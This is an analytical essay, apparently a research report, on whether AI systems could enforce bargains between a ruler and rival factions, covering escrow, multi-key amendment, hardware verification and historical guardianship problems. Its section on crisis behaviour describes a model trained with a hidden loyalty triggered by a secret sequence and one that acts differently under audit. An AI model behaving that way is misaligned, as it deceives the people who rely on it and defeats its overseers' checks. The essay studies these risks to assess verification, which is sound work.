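A ruler could also use a commitment device to make his threats believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists extortion among the dangers of commitment by AI agents, along with commitments that are mistaken or too rigid. The same enforcer that protects the general's ministry could seize the property of any faction that leaves the coalition. The people whom the ruler and his factions govern are not parties to the bargain, and its stability may come at their expense.

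The devices in the theorem never make mistakes, but an AI judge will. Suppose the faction keeps faith, so that the ruler gains 2 by betraying it. If the enforcer imposes a penalty *L* with probability *q* when he betrays, and wrongly imposes it with probability *e* when he keeps faith, it deters him only if

(*q* − *e*)*L* ≥ 2.

With a good judge (*q* = 0.9, *e* = 0.1), a penalty of 2.5 is enough, and an honest ruler loses 0.25 on average to wrongful punishment. With a poor judge (*q* = 0.5, *e* = 0.3), the penalty has to be 10, and an honest ruler loses 3 on average. That is everything he gained from the bargain, so he would do better with no enforcer, even if he and his supporters then betrayed each other. A harsher penalty can therefore make up for a poor judge only up to a point, beyond which no sensible ruler would agree to the bargain.

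### What could go into escrow?

The enforcer can penalise a ruler only by withholding or giving away something the ruler needs. The parties have to ask whether the ruler could seize whatever is in escrow, and whether he could build or buy a substitute.

| Held in escrow | How the ruler might seize it | What he might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | Order a bank in his own country to hand them over | New taxes and loans |
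| Weapons authorisation | Remove the locks from weapons his troops already have | Rifles, mercenaries, weapons without locks |
| Computing capacity | Occupy the data centre | Other computers, foreign providers, models that anyone can download |
| Appointments | Ignore the official register | Acting ministers, advisers, parallel agencies |

Money is the easiest of these to hold, especially in an account abroad, but the sums would have to be very large. In Myerson's island example, a ruler who faces only a weak court gains 260 by cheating his captains. To deter him, the escrow would have to hold something worth at least that much to him, which is nearly three years of the island's revenue. A man still fighting for the island doesn't have that much money. He could promise to pay future revenue into the account, but he could break that promise too, unless buyers of the island's exports paid the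 custodian directly.

Software locks on missiles, aircraft and drones seem a powerful way for an AI system to enforce the bargain, but they would restrict a ruler more in a war than in a purge. He needs only a few men with rifles and a car to get rid of a general. The locks could also leave the country exposed, because a foreign enemy might attack while he and the AI system were arguing over whether to release the weapons.

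Computing capacity would be worth holding in escrow if the army and the ministries came to depend on AI. Soldiers can capture a data centre, but they can't use an encrypted model without the key, which the custodian could keep elsewhere. The ruler's easiest way to escape the bargain would be to run a different model on other machines. That model might not be as good, but he would not need the best one to pay his guards and watch his rivals.

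An appointment is valuable only if other people act on it. The enforcer could keep the general's name in the register of ministers while the colonels took their orders from the ruler's brother-in-law. Stalin stripped the Politburo of power in much this way. To give the register some force, the parties could link it to the other items in escrow, so that only the registered minister could sign for the army's pay or release its weapons. The general's office would then be as secure as the escrowed money and weapons codes.

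*Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions that a party could escape a commitment more simply by shutting the agent down. The parties can guard against this by choosing what happens if the system stops responding. If weapons work only as long as the system keeps renewing their authorisation, a ruler who switches it off disarms himself. But he also disarms the country, and a power failure might do the same. An enforcer that destroyed what it held would go further, but a false alarm would be more dangerous.

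The escrow will probably be most effective on the day the parties sign, because the ruler has not yet had time to find substitutes for what it holds. A second guard force takes years to train. The contract should therefore treat creating such a force as a breach in itself, and the enforcer would have to act early, while the ruler still needed what was in escrow.

### Who may change the terms?

No bargain between a ruler and his supporters can last for decades without changes. Suppose a ruler and three factions each hold a digital key, and the enforcer accepts an amendment only if enough of them use their keys. The ruler receives 40 of every 100 in revenue, and each faction receives 20.

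If three keys out of four are enough, any three parties can rewrite the bargain against the fourth. The ruler and factions A and B could take C's 20 and divide it among themselves. If they also cancelled C's key and let two of the remaining three decide, the ruler and A could then do the same to B. B can foresee this and might refuse to join against C. But the ruler could then make the same offer to C and take B's share instead. Each faction may therefore agree to rob another because it fears being left out. The three factions could also take the ruler's 40.

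If every change needs all four keys, nobody can lose his share by amendment without his consent, but any one party can block every correction. Suppose the contract gives C a fifth of the revenue from an oilfield, and a drafting error means the share is calculated before costs are deducted. C has no reason to agree to a correction, or may demand a high price for it. A key can also become unavailable, for example when a faction leader dies and two men claim to succeed him. If each key is unavailable one time in ten, independently of the others, all four are available only 66 per cent of the time, while at least three are available 95 per cent of the time.

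One compromise would require three keys for ordinary repairs, plus the consent of any party whose share would shrink. Somebody would then have to decide which amendments reduce a share. For example, moving the army's payroll to another ministry might be sensible administration or the first step in stripping the general of his power. The dispute would go back to the AI judge, whose errors would matter as much here as in any other case.

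The keys also give the ruler a new reason to interfere in who leads each faction. If three keys are enough to change the bargain, he can change it by himself once he has installed his own men to lead two factions. If every key were required, he would need his own men leading all three.

Changing the enforcer's software can change the bargain as surely as changing its written terms. The rule for amending those terms would therefore also have to cover software updates and repairs, including those made by the system's own operators.

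### How long could the arrangement last?

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme form of the AI enforcer, in which groups with different values design AI systems that represent a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. They suggest this could solve commitment problems. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that an institution with AGI could pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years, and possibly trillions. They focus on what is feasible and say little about how likely it is.

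The institution would first have to preserve its aims. Digital files can be copied exactly, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. Stored AI judges, started afresh for each dispute, would interpret the aims in new situations. Other AI systems would do the daily work. They would have to keep learning, so their aims might drift. Forethought proposes resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise them, and taking majority votes among copies with different histories. If new information kept causing disagreement, a cautious institution could avoid using it and accept a safe but worse decision. It could still permit changes its founders had approved in advance, such as the result of a vote.

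*AGI and Lock-in* expresses less confidence that the systems would have the right aims to begin with and keep them. It treats an AI system as aligned if it competently pursues the institution's goals and departs from them only by accident. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to build such a system. But it argues that the problem is easier here than in general, because the systems need only be about as capable as humans and need not compete with less trustworthy AI. A dominant institution could ban its competitors and use slow, expensive methods to check its own systems.

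A ruler and his factions need a bargain that lasts only for decades, so they can do without much of this machinery. But the argument assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which an enforcer inside one country would not have. Foreign states could attack it, and the ruler could buy rival AI systems from abroad, so the enforcer might have to be competitive as well as trustworthy. The parties could give it command of the army and control of the country's computers. It would then be far better able to punish a ruler who broke his word, but no party could punish the enforcer.

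## What would rival factions have to verify before trusting the system?

If a ruler and his factions give an AI enforcer command of the army and later find that they misjudged it, they may be unable to take the army back. They have to check the system before they hand anything over, and no faction will take another's word for the result. Each needs to establish six things for itself:

- the system in operation is the one it inspected;
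- nobody can change the system alone;
- the system would survive an attempt to disable it;
- the information it receives is true;
- the guns, accounts and machines under its command will obey it;
- it will behave as agreed in rare cases where a great deal is at stake.

Most of the relevant research is about rival states that want to check each other's AI programmes under a treaty. Factions inside one country could use the same tools, but they would be more vulnerable. A minister who catches the ruler cheating may have no protection except the agreement, whereas a state that catches its rival cheating still has its own army and territory. The AI system that enforces the agreement may also be housed in a building that the ruler's soldiers can enter.

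### Is it the same system?

A hash is a number that a computer calculates from a file to serve as the file's fingerprint. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

Suppose an AI judge has only three weights. It counts 3 points if the ruler moves the general's troops to another ministry, 7 if he dismisses the general and 2 if he pays him late, and it orders a penalty when the total reaches 7. A toy hash multiplies the first weight by 31 and adds the second, then multiplies the result by 31 and adds the third, which gives 3,102. Every faction inspects the judge and records this number. If the ruler later changes the 7 to a 1, the hash becomes 2,916, and the factions know that someone has altered the file.

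But the ruler's engineers might have put the 1 there before the inspection. The factions would then write down 2,916, and years later the machine would still report 2,916. The check would succeed every time, even though this judge can never order a penalty, because all three breaches add up to only 6 points. A matching hash proves only that the file is the same, not that it does what the factions agreed to. Anyone could find the fault by reading three weights, but a large model has many billions, too many to read.

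It is also easy to find different weights with the same toy hash. For example, 3, 6 and 33 also give 3,102. Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 produce numbers of up to 78 digits, and nobody is known to have found two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

With ordinary software, the factions can also check that the file a machine runs was built from source code they have read. A compiler turns the source code into that file, and in a reproducible build, everyone who repeats this step gets exactly the same file. Each faction can therefore build the file on its own computer and compare hashes. The weights of an AI model come from training, however, and to reproduce them a faction would need all the training data, a great deal of computing power and calculations that agree to the last digit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an assessment of 20 mechanisms, describes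 a less demanding substitute in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and inspectors repeat only selected stretches between them. Ansari classes this as still needing research. Even a perfect version would show where the weights came from, but the factions would still have to work out what the weights do.

A hash of a file on a disk does not show that the machine is running that file. Remote attestation is meant to show what the machine is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report of the software it has loaded. A faction can check the signature remotely. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware-Backed Compute Governance* presents a proof of concept, made with Mithril Security,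 for an owner who leases a valuable model to a customer he does not trust.

According to *EnclaveX* (2026), users of such a system have to trust the maker of the hardware, but not the company that runs the data centre. The factions would therefore rely on a chip company, probably a foreign one, instead of the ruler. The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. Ansari cites a RAND study which found that the security features of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Ansari also cites a 2025 report that the protection did not yet cover work spread over several AI chips, which the largest models require.

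A ruler might also restart the genuine system from an old copy that has no record of his latest breach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes recent work on protected environments that have a secure clock and keep a continuous record of their own state, which should prevent this.

Sometimes the factions will want to check a verdict without seeing the evidence, for example when it includes each other's troop lists. A zero-knowledge proof would let them confirm that a particular model produced the verdict from particular sealed evidence. In theory this needs no special hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. They would also prove only that the system did the calculation correctly, so a proof could be valid even if the model had bad weights and the evidence was forged.

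In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises rival states to stop looking for a chip that both can trust. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build nuclear-inspection electronics that both sides would trust, and by Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya would instead have each side bring its own computer into an isolated room. Both computers receive the same evidence, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Simple optical parts, which both sides can inspect, copy the signals so that each side can see what the other's machine sends out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* specifies a gateway to block hidden signals, and estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration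 device in a few months.

States would have to use this method on random samples, because they run millions of computations a day. Factions could re-run every verdict, since a political judge gives few. They would have more trouble when the computers disagree and no verdict leaves the room. Cankaya proposes an investigation, using a procedure the two sides must agree on in advance, because a mismatch can come from a technical fault as well as from cheating. A ruler who had just dismissed the general would benefit from the delay.

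### Can anyone change it alone?

According to Ansari, changing a model through further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used in its original training. A ruler with access to the judge's weights could therefore alter its behaviour with relatively little computing power, so the factions need a machine that blocks any change they have not approved.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure for approving software changes. The machine calculates the hash of the proposed software and checks each signature on it against a list of authorised signers. It ignores duplicates and installs the software only if at least *k* of the *n* signers have signed. Small adjustments can require fewer signatures than a complete replacement.

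The factions can also divide a single key among themselves, such as the one that decrypts the model's weights. If the key is the number 7, the designers can draw a straight line that has height 7 at step zero and rises by 4 at each step. Three factions receive the heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two of them can redraw the line and find the 7. One faction alone has a single point, and a line through that point can have any height at step zero. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing about the key. With a suitable curve instead of a line, recovering the key takes three factions.

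Programmers can build both arrangements with existing methods. Both fail if someone can alter the chip that counts the signatures, and they show only that someone used the keys, possibly under threat of force. Who should hold the keys and who should make repairs are political questions.

The factions may consider some promises so important that no majority should ever be able to change them. Petrie and Aarne point out that this requires a part of the software that nobody can update. If an attacker later found a security flaw in that part, nobody could repair it without the cooperation of the people using the machine, and the ruler might be one of them.

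### A third party inside the hardware

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building many of these checks into hardware attached to AI chips. States might accept limits on their AI if a neutral inspector could confirm that their rivals were complying, but there is no inspector whom all the major powers would trust. A ruler and his factions also lack a third party they would all trust. Petrie and colleagues claim that their mechanisms, called flexHEGs, could "act as a trusted third party" between states.

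The design has two main components. The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer between the AI chip and the rest of the world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and it can sign and encrypt what leaves. Its plans would be public, so each side could look for back doors and check sample chips against the plans. In the version Petrie and Aarne find most promising, the processor is in the network card, which connects the chip to other machines.

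The second component is a sealed enclosure around both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If somebody opens it, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. This mechanism works separately from the guarantee processor so that nobody can set it off remotely.

The guarantee processor can produce signed receipts for the chip's work. When many chips train a model together, each passes on a receipt with its results, and the last chip can certify that the whole job used less than an agreed amount of computing power without revealing the exact amount. The processor can also enforce rules, which change only when enough of the agreed parties sign. The parties might require an update every three months, and the processor would block any chip that missed one.

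One proposed use, a binding commitment, comes close to what the ruler needs. The owner of a chip accepts a rule that he cannot remove for a fixed time, and others can verify that he cannot. A ruler could bind the army's computers for ten years to run only the model his factions had approved. But a guarantee processor can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Similarly, the processor could confirm that the army was using the approved model to plan troop movements, but it could not determine whether the plan was for an exercise or for the general's arrest.

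Much of this remains unbuilt. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a target of the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne cited a prototype that measured an AI chip's power consumption. They divided most of the remaining work into an enclosure that reveals tampering, the processor, an accurate record of each chip's computations, and software to check that record automatically. They estimated that the work would cost between 10 and 100 million dollars and that designing the processor alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. If manufacturers built the parts into new chips, they expected those chips to take another 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the older ones in advanced AI development.

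A year later, Ansari still classed flexHEGs as needing research, meaning they were technically plausible but had no working prototype. Ansari rated shared cryptographic control over AI training lower still, as speculative. *The Open-Weight Paradox* is somewhat more positive, finding that existing hardware can already protect a model's weights, though full control through chips is not yet available for most hardware.

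David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, originally proposed a more ambitious flexHEG that would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself, without reporting to anyone, and limit what future rules could require. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not do this, because people would have to believe the device was practically flawless, and no technology warrants that confidence until it has been widely used. They therefore expect occasional physical inspections, which require someone to give the inspectors access.

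### Would it survive an attack?

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responding enclosure, like the one planned for flexHEGs, reacts as soon as it detects tampering. Manufacturers have sold both kinds for decades to protect small security processors. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard, FIPS 140, and knew of no public report that anyone had broken them. But they thought states could probably defeat the best enclosures available. AI chips are also harder to seal than small processors, because a single chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure.

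Ansari argues that the hardware can be imperfect as long as cheating costs companies and criminals more than complying, and an attack by a state leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. Ansari also expects the number of chips to help, since even a state could hardly open and alter thousands of them one at a time.

Neither argument helps the factions much. A ruler has a state's resources and might need to attack only the few dozen chips on which the judge runs. Other governments can respond when the nuclear agency finds a broken seal, but a faction that finds one in the data centre may have no means of punishing the ruler for cheating. It is then in much the same position as a member of Myerson's weak court, who has to wait for the next challenger.

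A tamper-responding enclosure would at least prevent the ruler from using the captured system, by destroying its keys or chips. But he may only want to be rid of the system, in which case the enclosure would serve his purpose. Copies in several places, some of them abroad, would give the system a better chance of survival, but they would help only if the bank accounts and weapons still responded to them.

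Cankaya expects sealed hardware to need physical protection for the foreseeable future, by cameras, sensors or vetted guards from diverse backgrounds. At a data centre in the capital, those guards could be soldiers from each faction. But the enforcer was supposed to protect the minister who has no soldiers. If the factions need armed men to guard the machine, much of the bargaining power stays with those who already have troops.

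Cankaya's design also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. This is reasonable for a state that would lose a treaty if its rivals caught it, but less so for a ruler who is ready for an open break. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival if it alone had very powerful AI. It describes a power shift problem, in which a penalty that would deter a government today may seem trivial once that government is much stronger. The factions have a similar problem, because they will test the enclosure while the ruler is weak, but it has to withstand whatever he can use against it ten years later.

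### Is its information true?

Some physical facts are easy to check from a distance. For example, a ruler might claim that the computer running the enforcer is still in the agreed data centre when he has moved it to his palace. Ansari describes a test in which trusted servers send the computer's chip a coded question and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply comes back within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 300 kilometres from the server. Several servers can narrow the area down. The operator can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but he cannot make it seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years.

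Most facts in a political dispute can't be verified with physics in this way. A camera can digitally sign its pictures to show which camera took them and that nobody has altered them since, but the signature doesn't show whether the men in the picture are the general's soldiers or actors in uniform.

Independent sensors can reduce the risk. If three factions each install their own sensor, each sensor is wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. But if all three sensors depend on the same power supply or watch the same staged event, they will be wrong together, and the majority will be no more reliable than a single sensor. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend combining different kinds of measurement, because a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently.

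The enforcer would need testimony to interpret what its sensors record, and much of that testimony would come from people who depend on the ruler. More sensors might prove that the general boarded a plane on Tuesday, for example, but they would not show whether he went willingly.

### Will the machines obey?

The system can't enforce its verdicts if the bank ignores its payment orders or if the army's vehicles start without the system's permission. The factions can test its control of a bank account by having it move a small sum, and its control of weapons by holding drills and inspecting the control units.

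Inspection works well against large-scale cheating but can miss cheating on a small scale. Suppose the army has 10,000 vehicles that should move only with the enforcer's permission. If the ruler has secretly altered 500 of them, a random check of 60 vehicles will find at least one altered vehicle about 95 per cent of the time. But he might need only 20 to surround the palace and the radio station, and if he alters only that many, the same check will find one about 11 per cent of the time. A treaty between states can tolerate a few hidden machines because they seldom change the balance between two countries, but the same number in a capital city might decide who governs.

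An inspection is also valid only for the day it takes place. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEGs inside drones and other military systems could one day certify their configuration. They call this idea more speculative than the others because it is very difficult to prevent anyone from replacing the chip when a conflict begins, which is when the factions would most need the certification.

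AI chips may be easier to control than vehicles. Ansari describes a proposal in which chips need a licence that expires, and fall to 1 per cent of their normal performance if nobody renews it. The enforcer could then punish the ruler by letting the licence expire, without having to send an order that the ruler's soldiers could block. These chips would still have to be developed, and the scheme would work only if the ruler couldn't get enough ordinary ones.

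### How will it behave in a crisis?

The enforcer exists for a few extreme situations, such as an attempted coup or the arrest of a faction leader. The factions cannot observe how it behaves in these situations before they happen, so they can only test it on staged ones. If it passes 3,000 staged cases without a failure, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one in a thousand cases of the same kind. That result does not carry over to a real coup, because the information will be confused, the stakes will be real, and the ruler's advisers will have spent years looking for a situation that nobody thought to stage.

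Deliberately hidden behavior is harder to find than accidental errors. An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the people it appears to serve. The ruler's engineers might train the judge to decide cases fairly unless the evidence contains a certain sequence of 12 letters, and then to decide in the ruler's favor. There are about 95 million billion such sequences, so random testing would almost certainly miss the right one. A faction that tried a million every second would need roughly 3,000 years to go through them all.

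Besides testing the system, auditors therefore question it about its aims, search its training data for material that could have taught it a hidden objective, and study the patterns of activity inside the model. Researchers have sometimes used these methods to find hidden objectives that colleagues had planted in a model as an exercise. An audit that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a hidden objective, because nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its weights the way a programmer reads source code. A model may also recognise an audit and behave differently during it.

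Better hardware would help with part of this. Petrie and colleagues propose evaluations that hide the questions from the model's owner and the model from the examiner. A faction could then test the judge on its own scenarios without letting the ruler's engineers prepare for them. Receipts from training could show that all the training data came from collections that every faction had examined. They might also confirm that the developers had trained the model to follow a particular written set of principles, though Petrie and colleagues regard how to do this as an open problem. They add that a model may have no precisely defined goals to verify, and that it is very hard to design tests that still work when someone has deliberately trained the model to do badly on them.

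The factions might have trouble specifying what they want to verify. They can check a hash exactly, but to verify that the system enforces the bargain fairly, they would first have to define fairness for every situation that may arise. An AI judge is useful because nobody can list those situations in advance, and for the same reason nobody can prove that it will handle them correctly.

Taking majority votes among copies, as Forethought proposes, can correct errors that only some of the copies make. It would not expose a secret loyalty built into the original model, because every copy would share it.

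The factions can limit the damage an AI judge could do by restricting its powers. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a very small program does exactly what its specification requires. Such a program could control everything in escrow and let the judge trigger only a few listed actions, such as paying the general a fixed sum. The judge could still give a wrong verdict, but it could not seize the treasury or start a war. However, it would also be unable to respond to moves the factions had not foreseen.

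### How many of the six are within reach?

The factions could put changes to the system under joint control today, at least in software. They could also confirm that the running system is the one they inspected, if they trust the chip's manufacturer or re-run each verdict on their own computers. They should also be able to verify physical facts such as a machine's location once the timing test is developed, which Ansari expects to take engineering work but no new research.

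A large model running on hardware the ruler controls could plausibly be better protected within several years. Petrie and Aarne thought in 2025 that an enclosure that reveals tampering could be ready in one to three years. If it works, the factions will know when someone has attacked the system, but whether the system survives will still depend on guards and on copies outside the ruler's reach.

No known method would guarantee that the enforcer would keep control of its weapons throughout an armed struggle, that its information about people's motives is true, or that a large AI model would behave as agreed in a crisis. The factions can at least make cheating on weapons and information harder by adding inspections and sensors. The model's behaviour is the hardest of the six things to verify because more testing may not bring them any closer to an answer. For now, a cautious faction might let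 such a system hold a sum of money the faction could afford to lose, but would be unwise to give the system command of the army.

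## Would the people who maintain the enforcer become the real rulers?

An AI enforcer that commands the army can arrest a ruler who has broken his word, but it can also arrest one who has kept it if its engineers reprogram it. This is the guardianship problem, in which a guard strong enough to protect or restrain a ruler is also strong enough to replace him or help someone else do so. Rulers have always had this problem with their armies. An AI enforcer would shift some of the army's power to the people who repair the enforcer's software, run its computers and supply its electricity.

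### When does a guard turn on the ruler?

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, reduce the problem to a ruler, a general and a threat from outside the government, such as an invasion or a rebellion. The ruler chooses a general and gives him troops. The general decides whether to stage a coup, and whoever ends up in power must then face the threat.

Let *S* be the general's strength, which combines his competence with the resources he has, on a scale where the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. Let *T* be the strength of the threat. A coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the general defeats the threat with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). If he survives, he gets *b* as a loyal general or 1 as the new ruler. If he loses either fight he gets nothing, and a coup costs him *c* in any case. He stays loyal if

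*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

Suppose *S* is 4, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.2. The right-hand side is then 4, so the general stays loyal only if the threat is at least as strong as he is. Against a threat of 1, loyalty is worth 0.32 to him and a coup is worth 0.44. Against a threat of 12, loyalty is worth 0.1 and a coup is worth nothing, because he would probably lose the throne to the invaders soon after taking it.

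McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always avoid a coup by picking a competent general from a group that does well under the regime and, if necessary, giving him fewer troops than the war requires. In the example, a general with a strength of 2 would stay loyal even against a threat of 1, but his chance of defeating it would be 67 per cent instead of 80.

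The danger returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler expects a threat of 4 and allows the general a strength of 4, the general will stage a coup if he learns that the threat is only 1. If the ruler expects a threat of 1 and allows a strength of 2, the general stays loyal, but he has only a one-in-three chance of defeating the threat if it turns out to be 4.

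Factions that design an AI enforcer can't use the ruler's main remedy of keeping it too weak to overthrow him, because they want it to be able to do that. The people who run it would also know more than anyone else about what its sensors report and what it can do, which would give them the same kind of advantage as the better-informed general. They might want to rule even if the system itself, as the factions may hope, has no wish to and would gain nothing from a coup.

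A guard can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little reason to fight off an uprising. A data centre operator would be in a similar position, since the computers would be just as valuable to the next government. By letting the power fail during a purge, the operator could decide who governed without trying to govern.

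### Can guards watch one another?

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends. Leonid Hurwicz (2007) replies in his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, that the chain can be closed into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz says openly that this works if watching a guard is enough to keep him honest. The circle doesn't protect the treasure if the three guards would rather divide it among themselves.

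Hurwicz puts more trust in voters, who can dismiss a corrupt official's superior and so give that superior a reason to stop the corruption. A dictatorship has no such voters. Myerson's court of captains is the closest equivalent, but the captains can remove a ruler only because he needs them to fight. If they hand the army over to an enforcer, they lose that power over the ruler and have none over the enforcer's engineers.

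Hurwicz also believes that some people will enforce rules honestly because their ethical standards rule out corruption. He calls such people intervenors if they also have enough power, money or standing to influence others, and observes that well-run societies try to choose judges from among them. A trustworthy AI enforcer would be an artificial intervenor, but only if its makers gave it the right standards and its maintainers didn't change them.

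Some rules need no human guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit, though he considers such mechanical methods perhaps the least important kind of enforcement. An AI enforcer might also work without a guard, but unlike a tyre-slashing device, it could be secretly trained to spare particular people.

Hurwicz distinguishes a legal game, which contains only the moves that the rules allow, from the true game, which also includes illegal ones. A bargain between a ruler and his factions may be stable when each can only keep it or break it and take the penalty. But in the true game the ruler can also bribe the engineer who maintains the system that imposes the penalty, which could make the bargain unstable.

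### A stranger hired for a year

*Building a State*, by the economist Avner Greif, explains how the city of Genoa kept rival clans at peace for nearly 150 years with the help of a guard too weak to rule it.

Genoa's citizens formed a self-governing commune shortly after 1096 and elected consuls to lead it. The two strongest clans, the Carmadinos and the Manecianos, kept the peace because each feared the other's soldiers. When the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened the city in 1154, the clans cooperated more closely and won trading privileges around the Mediterranean. These privileges made control of Genoa more valuable, and in 1164, when the emperor no longer seemed dangerous, the clans went to war with each other. They fought mainly from 1164 to 1169 and from 1189 to 1194.

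In 1194 a new emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part and threatened to set up their own commune. The emperor's agent then proposed that a podestà, an outsider appointed by the emperor, should govern the city. Both clans accepted. The podestà died during the Sicilian campaign, and the Genoese chose a successor without consulting the emperor. Henry threatened to treat Genoa as a rebel city, but the Genoese kept appointing their own podestàs.

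A podestà usually served for one year as military commander, judge and administrator. He brought his own soldiers and judges. A council drawn from the different districts selected him under his predecessor's supervision. He and his close relatives could not socialise with the Genoese, marry into their families, buy property or trade in the city. Until Genoa built him a residence, he moved between quarters so that he would not grow close to any quarter's dominant clan. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and pay any fines before he left. He and his soldiers then had to stay away for several years.

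Genoa paid its podestà well, on condition that no clan dominated the city when his term ended. Its promise to pay was credible because the city needed to attract good candidates in later years. It recruited them from a handful of Italian cities, where officials read the contract aloud before the local assembly. The podestà also had a reputation to protect, since many other cities might hire him.

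Historians have disagreed about why this worked. Vito Vitale regarded the podestà as a professional administrator and thought the gains from cooperation kept the peace. Greif objects that the same gains had not kept the peace under the consuls. Jacques Heers thought the podestà's soldiers imposed peace on the clans, but Greif asks why, in that case, no podestà made himself dictator. In Greif's model, the podestà was weaker than either clan but could tip the balance between them.

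Suppose each clan has 10 units of strength and the podestà has 4. Myerson's formula for battles, with his exponent of 1.5, gives each clan an even chance against the other. If the podestà helps the clan under attack, the attacker's chance falls to 38 per cent. The podestà alone would have only an 8 per cent chance against the two clans together, so he does not try to seize the city.

Greif's model also explains why the podestà does not sell his help to an attacking clan. Once the clan controlled the city, it would pay him no more than the cost of fighting him, which is low because he is weak. His wage is therefore worth more to him than anything the clan could credibly promise. The clan under attack has to fight alongside him, because otherwise he will stand aside.

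The arrangement depended on the clans being about equally strong. If the attacker had 16 units instead of 10, it would have a 55 per cent chance of beating its rival and the podestà together. Each clan therefore had a reason to keep arming, and the podestà had no reason to stop them as long as neither became stronger than the other. Clans fortified their houses, built networks of clients and taught their children to take revenge. Families outside the two clans grew rich from trade and formed their own armed factions.

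The podestà system worked well in its first century. The value of Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year between 1191 and 1214, twice the rate of the previous three decades. But from 1311 the city began trying stronger military rulers, including the king of Germany, and after 1339 the podestà could no longer keep the peace. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the next 200 years.

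Nearby Pisa had a podestà from 1190, but he was a local count who served on behalf of the emperor. By 1199 the Visconti, Pisa's leading clan, had regained control of the city, and they controlled the office from then on. Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and the count's family in 1237. A faction that captured an AI enforcer in the same way could rule in its name without having to abolish it.

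### Guards who stayed

The Praetorian Guard protected the Roman emperors for more than three centuries. Its soldiers served for many years, lived in or near the capital and were for a long time the largest armed force there. In AD 41, officers of the Guard helped murder the emperor Caligula. The guardsmen then proclaimed his uncle Claudius emperor, and he paid them a large sum. In 193, they killed the emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

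The Janissaries, the standing infantry of the Ottoman sultans, began under restraints similar to the podestà's. The state took most of them as boys from Christian families, so they had no ties to the great Muslim families, and they could not marry or practice a trade. But they served for life, and over the generations they began to marry, open shops and enroll their sons. They overthrew and killed Osman II in 1622 and helped depose Selim III in 1807, after he had tried to build a new army that could replace them. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

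Both forces influenced who governed and what he had to pay them, though neither usually governed itself. The maintainers of an AI enforcer could gain the same kind of power without running any ministries, by asking for higher fees each year from a ruler who knew what they could do to him.

### Which of the podestà's restraints would carry over?

Some of the enforcer's maintainers could only stop it from working, while others could change whom it served.

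| Maintainer | How they could stop the enforcer | How they could turn it to their own use |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Withhold repairs | Train it to favour someone |
| Update signers | Refuse to approve a repair | Approve a harmful change |
| Data-centre operators | Switch off the machines | Let an attacker reach the machines |
| Electricity suppliers | Cut the power | Threaten a power cut unless they get their way |
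| Chip suppliers | Refuse to sell spare parts | Build a hidden weakness into the chips |
| Foreign vendors | End their support | Install an update that their own government wants |

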